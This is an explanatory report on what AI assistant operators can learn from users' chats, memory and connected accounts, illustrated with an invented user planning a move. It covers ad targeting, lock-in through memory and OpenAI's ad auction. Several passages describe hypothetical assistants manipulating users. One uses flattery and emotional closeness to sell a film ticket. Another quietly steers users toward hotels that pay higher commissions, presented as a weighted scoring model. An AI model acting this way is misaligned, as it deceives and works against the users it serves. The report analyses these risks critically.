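# AI personal assistants: what their operators can do with users' data, and who controls the assistant

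## What a personal assistant sees and who stands behind it

A personal AI assistant is a program that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Apple's Siri. Early versions mostly answered questions. Users can now ask an assistant to find a hotel confirmation in old email, draft a reply to their manager, or watch an inbox and act when a certain message arrives. To do any of this, the program needs access to the user's accounts.

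The *operator* is the company that runs the assistant and receives what users tell it. Over time, a user's requests give the operator an *intent stream*, a running record of what that person wants, plans and is deciding. Search engines also collect information about what people want, but mostly as separate questions, while an assistant can connect one conversation with the next. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion essay on an OECD website, bases its argument on this contrast. Earlier voice assistants played a song or reported the weather, and *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, by the campaign group Privacy International, calls them "usually quite constrained". Today's assistants form a *personal-assistant layer*, software between a person and their apps, shops and services that receives the person's requests and acts on them.

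### From chat history to agents

Chat history is the stored text of past conversations. It holds what the user typed, spoke or uploaded, along with the assistant's replies.

*Memory* consists of the facts and past chats that an assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. A remark about a diet can shape a restaurant search weeks later, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to word its web queries. OpenAI offers users a summary of what ChatGPT remembers but warns that the summary can leave things out. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

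A *connector* is a permission that lets an assistant read or act in another account, such as email, a calendar or a bank. Through connectors the operator receives information the user never told the assistant. Some of it is years older than her first chat, and much of it was written by other people. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that when a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact, Google also processes personal data about the contact. Users can decide how often the assistant must ask before it acts. ChatGPT's options range from asking every time to allowing all actions, but OpenAI notes that this setting changes only when ChatGPT asks. It does not narrow the access the user granted when she connected the account.

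*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the term "agents" for systems that pursue complex goals on their own with only light human supervision. An agent can expose every step of an errand to its operator. When Gemini works through a remote browser, Google processes the pages Gemini opens and the cookies that keep the user logged in. When Gemini operates Android apps, it takes screenshots, which human reviewers examine if the user has left activity saving on. ChatGPT can run a task each time a matching message reaches Gmail, so data can move while the user is asleep.

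### A resignation and a move

Nora, an invented user, works for an insurer in Pittsburgh. She plans to resign and move to Denver but has told nobody at work. To get help, she links her email, calendar and payment card account to an assistant.

Since June 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to connect their financial accounts through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to apps. The service covers more than 12,000 institutions. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts.

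| Source | What Nora states | What the operator can observe | What it could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | She will resign after the March bonus; her manager must not find out | When she writes, from which general area, which drafts she returns to | How settled the decision is, how worried she is |
| Email | She wants a polite reply to a recruiter | The recruiter's offer, a landlord's questions, her sister's messages about their mother | The lowest salary she would take, a family reason for the move |
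| Calendar | She needs a free Thursday afternoon | Interviews under the label "dentist", a weekly physiotherapy session | A resignation date, a health condition |
| Payment card | She has a savings goal | Balances, purchases, debts | How many months she could live without pay |

Nora's statements and the contents of her accounts are mostly factual, but the inferences are guesses. A "dentist" entry may really be a dental appointment, yet an operator can act on a wrong guess as easily as on a right one. Some guesses require combining sources. The calendar alone shows a busy Thursday, but together with the recruiter's email and the bank balance it gives a likely resignation date, which no single account contains and which Nora's employer would want to know.

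OpenAI's demonstration of the finance feature illustrates what a connector adds. When a user without linked accounts asked for a savings plan, ChatGPT gave general tips, such as cooking at home on weeknights. With accounts linked, it drew on the user's $110,000 salary and about $1,620 of spending on restaurants and drinks since February, and estimated that the user could save roughly $705 a month. OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature, but the second answer is clearly more useful because the operator has more of the user's data.

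### Who holds which layer

The assistant on Nora's phone relies on the phone and its operating system, an assistant app, a model that generates the answers, and connected services such as a mailbox or a bank. A different company can provide each of these.

Suppose Nora has an iPhone. Apple makes the phone and its operating system, and it also runs the assistant. Apple (2026) describes Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, as able to search messages, email and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and act across apps. Apple released it in September. Its underlying model draws heavily on a competitor's, since Google (2026) and Apple announced in January that Apple's next models would build on Gemini. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks run on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. If Nora uses Gmail, Google also runs one of the services connected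 to the assistant. The Siri app also lets her switch quickly to ChatGPT, which has a different operator (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

So Google is involved in Siri at several points but doesn't operate it. Whether Google receives Nora's data at those points is a separate question, and Apple's answer depends partly on *confidential computing*, which means processing data in protected hardware that proves which software it runs and hides the data from the machine's owner. Apple states that its cloud system doesn't store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that Apple keeps complete control of the software even on Google's machines. It promises to publish that software for outsiders to inspect. In June it also wrote that the Google-hosted part would get the full set of protections only gradually, during a summer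 preview. These are Apple's descriptions of its own design, though they are unusually checkable.

On a Pixel phone with Gemini, Google makes the device, the operating system, the assistant and the model. If the user opts in to a feature called Personal Intelligence, Google can also give the assistant data from the user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos and YouTube history, as well as saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. Nora could plan most of her move without involving any other company.

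Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points out that the owner of the operating system can also decide who else reaches the data in a user's apps, and could admit only its own assistant on security grounds. Rivals want *interoperability*, the ability of their products to use the same device or service functions as the owner's. The EU requires some interoperability from *gatekeepers*, large platforms that it has designated under its Digital Markets Act and that have special duties. Disputes over phone access are already under way. Privacy International supports equal access but thinks that extending it from one company to five doesn't solve the main problem, because no company should have such deep access without protection against abuse.

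### Reading, keeping and reusing

Nora asks when the recruiter's offer expires, and the assistant reads the email to answer her. In principle, her data need not be used for anything beyond that task.

The answer stays in her chat history, and the assistant may save the date to its memory. If she disconnects Gmail, the assistant can no longer open her mailbox, but OpenAI and Google both keep her existing conversations. OpenAI deletes synced bank data within 30 days of disconnection, but not the figures that appear in her chats. Google keeps saved Gemini activity for 18 months by default and chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years. If the user has turned saving off, it keeps chats for 72 hours.

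OpenAI also limits how it reuses data for other purposes. It promises not to train its general models on data directly from connected Google apps, or to use that data to target or serve ads. The exceptions are conversations the user submits as feedback, material she copies or uploads into the chat herself, and anything included in ChatGPT's response. The last exception is broad. If the reply to Nora mentions that the Denver offer, at $96,000, expires on 14 March, the exception covers both the salary and the date. She can keep them out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", but that setting doesn't control their use in advertising.

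Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* similarly says that Gemini refers to emails and photos to produce a reply, but that Google does not train on them directly. Google does train on prompts and responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. A user who hears "we don't train on your email" may not realise that Google can train on Gemini's answer about that email once it has taken those steps.

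It also matters who does the reusing. *First-party use* is the operator's own use of the data, for example to choose ads, without handing it to anyone. *Third-party sharing* passes the data to another company, such as an advertiser or a tracking service. Google's statement that it does not sell personal information concerns sharing. An operator could honour such a promise to the letter and still choose ads from everything a user has ever told it. (Google separately states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and that it will tell users if this changes.)

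Some sharing happens at the user's request. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that a connected app may receive relevant conversation content, existing memories and the user's approximate location. If Nora looks for apartments through a property app inside ChatGPT, the app's owner may learn more than her search terms, and the owner's privacy policy governs what happens to that data.

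A *contextual ad* depends only on the current conversation, as when Nora asks for a packing checklist and sees an ad for a moving company. A *personalised ad* also draws on past chats, memory or earlier behaviour, as when she asks for a soup recipe a week later and sees the moving company again. The two are harder to tell apart in an assistant than on a web page, because memory or a connector may already have put an old fact into the current conversation. OpenAI, which shows ads in ChatGPT, has its own rules about which signals it uses. An operator that sells ads may also promise *answer independence*, meaning that advertising does not change the assistant's answers.

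### Contextual integrity

Nora's information is not secret. The recruiter knows the salary, the physiotherapist knows about her back, and her sister knows why she wants to be nearer their mother. But Nora would mind if any of it turned up in the wrong place. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity* is that privacy is intact when information flows as people would expect from the setting in which they shared it. A flow has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information and terms on which it is shared. Changing any one of these can make a proper flow improper.

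Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the idea with an assistant that schedules a medical appointment. It may need to give the clinic the user's name and medical history, but it should withhold her financial information. In Nora's case, it is appropriate for the assistant to offer the recruiter her free afternoons, but not to explain those afternoons to her current employer. A breach can also happen without an outsider. If the operator reads the recruiter's email to answer Nora's question and then uses the salary to pick an ad, the data stay within the company, but the terms of their use have changed.

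Contextual integrity has a particular weakness when applied to assistants, because people use them so that information will cross settings. Nora, for example, wants her bank balance to inform her choice of apartment. Expectations about assistants are also new, and operators help form them through their notices and defaults. Contextual integrity is good at identifying information flows that need justification, but it does not settle whether the justification succeeds or whether anyone ends up worse off.

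### Three uses of the position

This report covers what an operator can deliberately do with data it holds lawfully, or at least openly. It does not cover theft by hackers or accidental leaks caused by faults, which have different culprits and remedies.

The operator can sell advertising based on what the assistant learns about users' intentions. Privacy International expects this because Google and Meta earn their money from ads and Amazon earns its from market placement. That is an inference from their business models, not evidence of what any assistant does now.

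*Aggregation* is the combining of data from separate sources into one profile that reveals more than any of them alone. It does not depend on ads. Privacy International gives the example of a playlist of depressing songs. The music service knows that someone is listening to it, but an assistant could combine that fact with the person's latest text messages and draw conclusions about their mood and its cause. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the same problem with several agents. A calendar agent, a financial planner and a web-browsing agent may each use only the data that suits its task, but a company that operates all three could combine what they collect.

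*Lock-in* means that leaving a service is so hard that users stay even when a rival is better. After a year, Nora's assistant holds her history, her connectors and a set of half-finished tasks, and a new assistant would start with none of them. How hard it is for her to switch depends partly on what she can take with her. Google already lets users import chats from other AI services, which makes it easier to move to Gemini, but a transcript doesn't carry over permissions or tasks.

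## Theoretical arguments on what an operator gains from knowing intent

In December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, published *Beware the Intention Economy* in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. They use *intention economy* to mean "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'", where companies would buy and sell signs of what a person is about to do. It would grow out of the attention economy, in which advertisers pay for people's time, for example by buying a slot beside a video.

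Their main example, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints, is a film ticket. An advertiser can already pay to suggest a film to someone tonight. Through an assistant, it could also bid on something the user has only hinted she might do. The assistant would mention her remark about feeling overworked and offer to book the film they had discussed, using her own vocabulary and as much flattery as she tends to like.

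Chaudhary and Penn describe this market as a race among established technology companies, which have the infrastructure and data to compete for an early lead in persuasive technology. They also describe it as turning intent into a product, including kinds of intent that companies could not previously reach. The product combines detailed sorting of what people reveal in ordinary language with personalised manipulation through flattery and emotional closeness. But an operator can sort without manipulating. For example, it could profit from knowing that Nora needs boxes for her move to Denver without changing what she wants.

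Much of the article's evidence is what companies have said in public. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the article mentions a 2023 call by OpenAI for "data that expresses human intention", and a Shopify product director who said that year that chatbots were coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent". Nvidia's chief executive has talked about using language models to work out intention and desire. Meta released a research dataset on human intent in 2021. Apple's App Intents, a 2024 framework for connecting apps to Siri, includes tools for predicting what someone might do next.

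The OpenAI line comes from *Data Partnerships*, in which the company asks organisations for material to train its models. It wants long-form writing or conversations instead of disconnected snippets, turns down datasets containing personal information, and does not mention advertising. Apple's tools predict actions so that the phone can suggest them. Any useful assistant has to infer what its user is trying to do, so these statements show that the companies want this ability but do not show that they plan to sell the resulting predictions. Chaudhary and Penn themselves called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality" when they wrote. Part of it has since become real. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August 2026. OpenAI matches those ads to the conversation, which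 is closer to search advertising than to selling forecasts about people.

The phrase "intention economy" once meant nearly the opposite. In his 2006 *Linux Journal* essay *The Intention Economy*, Doc Searls complained that advertising was almost all waste. A friend's Google ad had needed about 100,000 showings to get a handful of clicks. Searls wanted buyers to announce what they needed and sellers to compete for them. A skier, for example, would tell the whole car-rental market that she was looking for a four-wheel-drive SUV in Park City from 20 to 25 March, with no prepaid petrol and no insurance. Searls believed no single company's platform could contain such a market.

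Both markets use the same information. If Nora sends her request to the sellers, they compete by offering her lower prices, but if the operator holds the request, they compete by bidding more for ads from the operator. An assistant could run Searls's market far better than anything available in 2006, provided it worked for the buyer.

### What an advertiser will pay

The most an advertiser should bid to show an ad once is its margin on a sale multiplied by the probability that the ad produces one:

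bid = margin × probability of sale

Suppose a company earns $40 on each order of moving supplies. If 1% of people who see its ad place an order, showing the ad once is worth $40 × 1%, or $0.40. If the operator can pick out people who are about to move, and 3% of them order, each showing is worth $1.20. These figures and those in the hotel and memory examples below are illustrative.

The tripling overstates what the operator gains, because good targeting mostly finds the same buyers in a smaller group. If 1,000 users each see one ad for moving supplies and ten of them order, the showings are worth $400 to the seller. If the operator instead shows the ad to only 300 users, who include nine of those ten buyers, it reaches the 3% rate, but the showings are worth only $360. The gain comes from the other 700 showings, which the operator can now sell to companies whose customers are among those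 users. If every showing finds an advertiser willing to pay $1.20, the thousand are worth $1,200. An operator therefore gains most when it knows about many kinds of intent and has many advertisers to match, which favours a general assistant over a specialised one.

The operator also doesn't collect the whole bid. In many ad auctions, the winner pays roughly what the runner-up offered. If one seller values Nora's attention at $1.20 and the next at $0.40, the operator receives about $0.40. When advertisers know very precisely what a person wants, only one may be interested in bidding, so an operator sometimes earns more by telling them less than it knows. It also has good reason to keep the intent data rather than sell it, because it can then sell access to the same person again next week. The bid model therefore predicts that operators will use intent data themselves more than they will share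 it with third parties.

An ad's value also depends on how much it *increases* the probability of a purchase. If Nora already has the boxes in her basket, an ad for them is worth nothing to the seller. It is worth more before she has chosen a shop, and perhaps before she has thought about boxes at all. *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects*, an essay from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes an extreme case in which companies bid to make someone curious about expensive sustainable shoes before she realises she needs shoes, though it concedes that this picture is "probably too dystopian". A probability near zero leaves the most room for an increase, but the formula doesn't imply that the increase is easy to achieve.

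The probability that a user will click an ad is hard to estimate when the ad appears inside a written answer. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) describes an evaluator trained on the reactions of simulated users because real click records were lacking. Its estimate of the intent to click is used in a payment rule under which advertisers do best by bidding honestly. The estimate has not yet been calibrated against live users.

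### Recommending the hotel that pays more

Suppose that Nora asks the assistant for one hotel for her apartment-hunting trip, and that hotels pay the operator a commission on bookings. The operator might rank hotels by a score:

score = value to the user + λ × commission

The weight λ (lambda) is how much user value the operator will give up for one unit of commission. When λ is zero, the operator considers only the user's benefit. Hotel A is worth 40 to Nora and pays the operator a commission of 2, while Hotel B is worth 34 to her and pays 12.

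| λ | Score of hotel A | Score of hotel B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 34 | A |
| 0.5 | 41 | 40 | A |
| 0.6 | 41.2 | 41.2 | tie |
| 1 | 42 | 46 | B |

Hotel B is worth 6 less to Nora and 10 more to the operator, so it scores higher when 10λ exceeds 6, or λ exceeds 0.6. At λ = 1 the score is the sum of what the two of them get, and hotel B gives them more in total. If the operator passed 7 of its 12 on to Nora as a discount, she would have 41 and the operator 5, and both would do better than with hotel A. A commission therefore need not hurt the user. Nora loses here because the operator keeps all of it and she never learns that it influenced the choice.

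She is also unlikely to notice the loss of 6, because hotel B is decent and she has not stayed at hotel A to compare. If luck with the weather, the room and the neighbours typically shifts the value of a stay by 10 in either direction, she would need about a dozen stays before an average shortfall of 6 stood out from chance, and she would have to know that 40 was the right benchmark. By contrast, she would notice at once that a hotel worth only 5 to her was a bad choice. An operator that wants to keep its users will therefore prefer many small losses to a few large ones.

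Engineers already build systems with such a weight. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) presents a recommender whose weight, λ, trades advertising revenue against fit with users' past choices. When λ is high, the recommender systematically replaces ordinary items with ads. On data from Steam, a video-game shop, the trade-off is nearly linear, so an operator could predict how much quality it would lose for each extra unit of revenue. A similar weighting can also protect users. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) combines user benefit and platform revenue in one objective so that the auction discourages ads that damage the answer. How much this protects users depends on the weight the operator chooses.

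The weight can arise without anyone choosing it. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a platform adjusts its rankings and sellers adjust their listings, each by trial and error. High bidders end up in the positions that an AI shopping agent is biased towards, although neither side set out to exploit the bias. Asking an operator whether it intends to steer users would not detect this.

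*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) examines whether consumers benefit from knowing how a platform ranks products. The platform has two products, one of which earns it more. The consumer sees one first and must spend effort to see the other. When she doesn't know how the platform orders them, it always does best by putting the more profitable product first, so she learns nothing from the product's position. When she does know, the platform has to make the order informative if it wants to influence her. This helps consumers who were moderately hopeful about the profitable product, but it hurts doubtful consumers who can't spare the effort to look further.

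Two of their results bear on assistants. A non-binding norm against using personal data to rank products can help the platform, because trusting consumers no longer infer anything from the ranking and the platform can put the profitable product first without arousing suspicion. A platform can therefore promise privacy and still steer consumers. If the platform can also send a separate recommendation, disclosing how that recommendation works does not make consumers better off, because the profitable product still comes first. An assistant both ranks options and talks about them, so a rule that covered only what it says would miss the ranking.

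### Memory that cannot move

Call the monthly value of an assistant's accumulated memory M, the share of it that a user can take elsewhere s, and the monthly advantage of the best rival a. By switching she gains a and loses (1 − s) × M. She stays while

a < (1 − s) × M

and the operator can worsen its terms, through a higher price, more ads or poorer recommendations, until the gap closes.

Suppose the assistant's memory of Nora is worth 8 a month to her and she can't transfer any of it. If a rival is otherwise equally good, the operator can make her up to 8 a month worse off before she leaves. If she can transfer three quarters of the memory's value, she loses 2 a month by switching, and the operator's margin falls to 2. A rival that is better by 3 a month would then win her, but it could not if none of the memory were portable.

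The hotel example is part of this one. Nora would tolerate a loss of 6 a month, even one she has noticed, if leaving would cost her 8, but not if it would cost her 2. She can't weigh losses she doesn't notice, so portability limits only the harm that users can see.

The model treats the loss of memory as permanent, although a new assistant would learn. If Nora lost 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the four months after switching, her total loss would be 20, and a rival better by 2 a month would make up for it in ten months. A patient user is therefore less locked in than the formula implies. The loss may be larger for people who have confided in an assistant, and *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that it then becomes psychological as well as practical.

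*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history first among switching costs and notes that US laboratories already have large user bases subject to them. It expects users to switch anyway when a rival's advantage in price and performance is large enough, as the inequality implies. The inequality omits the competition to sign people up. An operator that expects to profit from locked-in users will compete hard for them early, with free months or generous allowances, which compensates users in advance for some of their later loss. Economists therefore disagree about how much switching costs harm competition. Empirical studies of platforms mostly associate lower switching costs with more switching and stronger competition, but *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) notes that some researchers doubt this holds everywhere.

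An established operator has little reason to raise s by itself. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) reach this result in *Beyond Provenance*, which models AI memory as an asset that the user and the platform maintain together, and they find that the arrangement perpetuates itself. An operator short of users has the opposite interest, at least for incoming memory, which would explain Google's chat import. Chen and colleagues also find a drawback to portability. Memory stays accurate only if the person keeps correcting it, and each additional service that uses it exposes her further. In their model, wider reach improves access today but leaves less memory in the long run. This result depends on people responding to exposure by supplying less information, which is plausible for details about health or money but less so for a preference for aisle seats.

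### Two warnings from early 2026

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders responded that month with *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* on the blog Schneier on Security. They cite Google as a precedent. It has earned more than $1.6 trillion since 2001 from advertising, which typically brings in 80 to 90% of its revenue. They argue that Google's results now serve the company better than the searcher, and that paid placements are sometimes hard to tell from ordinary ones. They expect AI to influence people more subtly. Someone who asks an assistant about a holiday cannot tell whether it named an airline because the airline suits her or because the company gets a kickback. They have the same worry about political questions, where a party might pay to influence the answers.

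Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, resigned from OpenAI in February, the week the ad tests began, after two years of research there on how to build and price models. Her *New York Times* essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, argues that advertising would change the terms on which ChatGPT's users have already disclosed "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". They confided their medical fears and their beliefs about God partly because they thought they were talking to something without an agenda of its own. She does not object to ads as such.

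OpenAI's principles require ads to be clearly labelled, to sit below the answer and not to influence it. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". In the terms of the hotel model, λ would start at zero and rise. She cited as evidence Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and votes on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving users more control had made private information public.

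There is precedent for the first half of this forecast, that services without ads later add them. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) pointed out that Google's search engine, Facebook and Instagram all began without ads, and advised scepticism of OpenAI's claim that it had no interest in putting them into ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing them about fifteen months later. But a service can carry ads without letting them change its answers, and the Facebook case concerns privacy and governance, not corrupted recommendations. Hitzig and Schneier and Sanders base their prediction that ads will change answers mainly on the operator's incentive.

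### Search advertising already sells intent

Someone who types "movers Pittsburgh to Denver" has declared an intention, and advertisers have bid on such phrases for decades. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes keywords as a natural code for what a searcher wants, and puts Google's 2024 advertising revenue at over $260 billion. *Conversable Economist* only partly accepts that the intention economy is new, and notes that Vance Packard wrote about the commercial manipulation of wants in *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957.

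This is a good reply to the bid model. If a search query already raises the chance of a sale from 1% to 3%, the assistant contributes only the increase beyond 3%. That increase may be small for moving boxes but could be larger where a need emerges over a long conversation. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* gives the example of a family holiday in New York, where the conversation moves from attractions to hotels, transport and budget, and a keyword rarely reveals a budget. Knowing Nora's salary and deadline might not help much in selling her boxes, but it might help a good deal in working out what price she would accept.

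The comparison with search is a weaker reply to the concern about steering. A user who suspects a search engine of favoring one hotel can scroll down to the others, but an assistant that names only one hotel leaves nothing to compare it with. Search also offers no precedent for lock-in through memory, because a person who leaves a search engine loses little that she has taught it.

### Reputation and competition

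Operators also need users to trust them. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant comparing several brands has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue, and recommends that merchants build openly commercial agents of their own. That holds as long as the merchants pay the operator nothing, or all pay the same. If hotel B offers the operator 12 and hotel A offers 2, the operator has a reason to favour hotel B. Schneier and Sanders see trust as a way for companies to stand out, especially those that rely on subscriptions.

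Reputation can deter steering only if people can detect it. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which an advertising label on a product that users had asked for lowered their trust in the AI. Unlabelled steering does not lower trust until someone exposes it, so an operator has a reason to leave the label off. Conversational persuasion also seems able to sell, judging by the book-choice experiments summarised in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Outsiders have a better chance of detecting unlabelled steering than customers do, because a researcher could collect thousands of recommendations, compare them with commission rates and find a pattern that no single traveller would notice. Reputation is therefore a stronger deterrent where outsiders can run such tests. A legal duty of loyalty would in effect require λ to be zero, but enforcing it would take the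 same kind of evidence.

More competition does not automatically help. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a market something like Searls's, in which the user's own agent compares offers from rival platforms. A platform can exaggerate how well its product fits without changing the product. If the agent takes these claims at face value, the platforms can all end up claiming a perfect fit, with none able to gain by claiming less on its own. The agent then learns nothing from the claims and picks at random.

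The agent can do better by recording how far each platform's past products fell short of its claims and discounting new claims accordingly. But it learns only from what the user consumes, and each platform needs its own record, so the number of purchases required to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In the worst-case example, 20 platforms all claim to be perfect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the user's old platform is worth 0.5, one newcomer is worth 1 and the other 18 are worth nothing. Over her first ten purchases she averages at most 0.15, less than a third of what she got from her old platform. In simulated markets, users with such records ended up ahead of those who stayed on one platform, but in a test based on Amazon data they still did worse on average.

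Zheng and colleagues also assume that the agent works only for the user and learns the exact value of each purchase. An operator's assistant that can earn commissions is not certain to meet either condition. Competition between assistants might still restrain it, but a rival would first have to overcome the memory margin.

### Who pays for free access

The best argument for ads is that they fund access for people who cannot pay. Hitzig concedes this, noting that top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. Ji and colleagues model a single dominant platform that chooses the quality, ads and price of each plan. Without ads, the platform offers nothing useful to the people who value quality least, because a good cheap plan would tempt higher-paying customers to switch to it. If consumers' valuations of quality are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cut-off θ solves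 2θ − 1 = 0, so half the consumers go without. Ad revenue can make some of them profitable to serve.

Other users lose out from this in a way they may not see. The middle plans, which carry some ads, get lower quality. This leaves premium subscribers with a worse plan to fall back on, so the platform can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Some users of the fully ad-funded plans gain, while middle and premium subscribers lose. In some settings, a moderate cap on advertising is better for consumers as a group than either a ban or no limit. The model includes no rival platforms and assumes that ads make the service less useful, so it does not show how large either effect is in practice.

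So far the subsidy looks modest. ChatGPT's $1 billion a year in ad revenue comes to about $1.25 for each of the 800 million weekly users Hitzig mentions, though many of them see no ads and the business is young.

Hitzig argues that operators don't have to choose between running ads and excluding people who can't pay, and offers three alternatives. The first is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for valuable work, such as writing property listings, to subsidise everyone else. The second keeps the ads but gives an independent board binding power over which conversations can be used to target them. The third hands users' data to a trust or cooperative like MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records. Only the surcharge replaces the advertising money, but businesses could avoid it by moving to an operator that doesn't charge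 it. The American telephone fund that Hitzig cites as a precedent avoids this problem because the law makes every carrier contribute.

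## Company documents and user surveys: the stated rules and what people expect

Zoë Hitzig predicted that OpenAI would follow its first advertising rules and loosen later ones. Outsiders can check whether the rules have loosened, because OpenAI publishes them and has revised them several times since it began testing ads in February 2026. Checking whether OpenAI follows them requires outside measurement of what happens on its servers.

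### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts have no ads, and neither do Temporary Chats. OpenAI also withholds ads from accounts it believes belong to people under 18. When a stated age isn't enough, it predicts the person's age from the account's history, including the times of day they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. How people use ChatGPT therefore helps determine whether they see ads, as well as which ads they see.

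Nora would see no ads for now. OpenAI offers the bank connection she uses only to Plus and Pro subscribers, so the users who share the most about their finances see no ads. If she went back to the Free plan to save money for the move, she would see ads, and OpenAI could use the chats already in her account to help choose them.

### From conversation to ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises OpenAI's October 2026 description of its ad system. Suppose Nora, now on the Free plan, asks how to pack a kitchen for a long move. One model writes the answer. Separately, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and *embeddings* (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) and uses them to search the available ads. A language model trained for the job interprets the chat and selects candidate ads.

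Filters then remove ads that break OpenAI's policies, fall outside the advertiser's targeting or duplicate another ad. An auction chooses among the rest and sets the price. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction for the remaining ad. Nora sees the labeled ad below the answer.

Advertisers have limited control over where their ads appear. They can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their product might be relevant, but OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, warns that hints are not exact-match keywords and guarantee nothing. OpenAI's system also considers the ad's text and the web page it links to.

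Nora's settings determine how much of her history the system can use:

| Setting | What OpenAI may use to choose ads |
|---|---|
| Personalised ads on | The current chat, including replies that ChatGPT has personalised; general location and language; past chats and memory; her reactions to earlier ads |
| Personalised ads on, "Past chats and memory" off | The same, without past chats and memory |
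| Personalised ads off | The current chat; general location and language |
| Ads-free version of the Free plan | Nothing, because there are no ads |

Ad personalisation appears to be on by default for users in the United States. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), described past chats as an ordinary part of matching ads to users, and the help page explains how to turn personalisation off.

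The phrase about personalised replies matters because OpenAI's promise not to target ads with data from connected Google apps makes an exception for ChatGPT's responses. When personalisation is on, the current chat is a signal for choosing ads, and a reply about the recruiter's offer is part of that chat. OpenAI lists personalised replies only under personalised ads, which suggests that they don't count when Nora turns personalisation off. But the system would still use "what you're discussing" in that chat, and it would be hard to separate her discussion of the offer from the reply that brought it up.

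### What the bids do

The launch announcement mentioned only relevance as the basis for choosing between competing advertisers, while the current help page lists both relevance and advertisers' bids. OpenAI's guide for advertisers calls the method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also pay for views, or ask the system to favour people likely to buy.

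In the textbook version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its estimated chance of a click. The ad with the highest score wins, and its advertiser pays just enough per click to have beaten the runner-up. Suppose a moving company bids $4 and a storage firm bids $5 for the space under Nora's packing question. The click rates here are invented.

| What the system uses | Moving company's score | Storage firm's score | Winner and price per click | OpenAI's income per showing |
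|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current chat only | $4 × 1.5% = $0.06 | $5 × 1.6% = $0.08 | Storage firm, $3.75 | $0.06 |
| Current chat and past chats | $4 × 3% = $0.12 | $5 × 1.6% = $0.08 | Moving company, $2.67 | $0.08 |

Past chats show that Nora has a date and a destination, so the system doubles its estimate for the moving company. That company wins and pays less per click than the storage firm would have. OpenAI earns a third more per showing without telling either company anything about Nora. Its gain is smaller than the improvement in the estimate because the runner-up's score sets the price, as in the simple bidding model.

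OpenAI's actual weights may differ from the textbook ones. OpenAI says its auction aims to maximise value to users as well as advertisers, so relevance may cover more than the chance of a click.

### What advertisers receive and what they send

OpenAI tells advertisers how many people viewed and clicked their ads, what the ads cost, and how many sales or sign-ups followed. It says that advertisers never receive users' chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses, and that it never sells them user data. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages.

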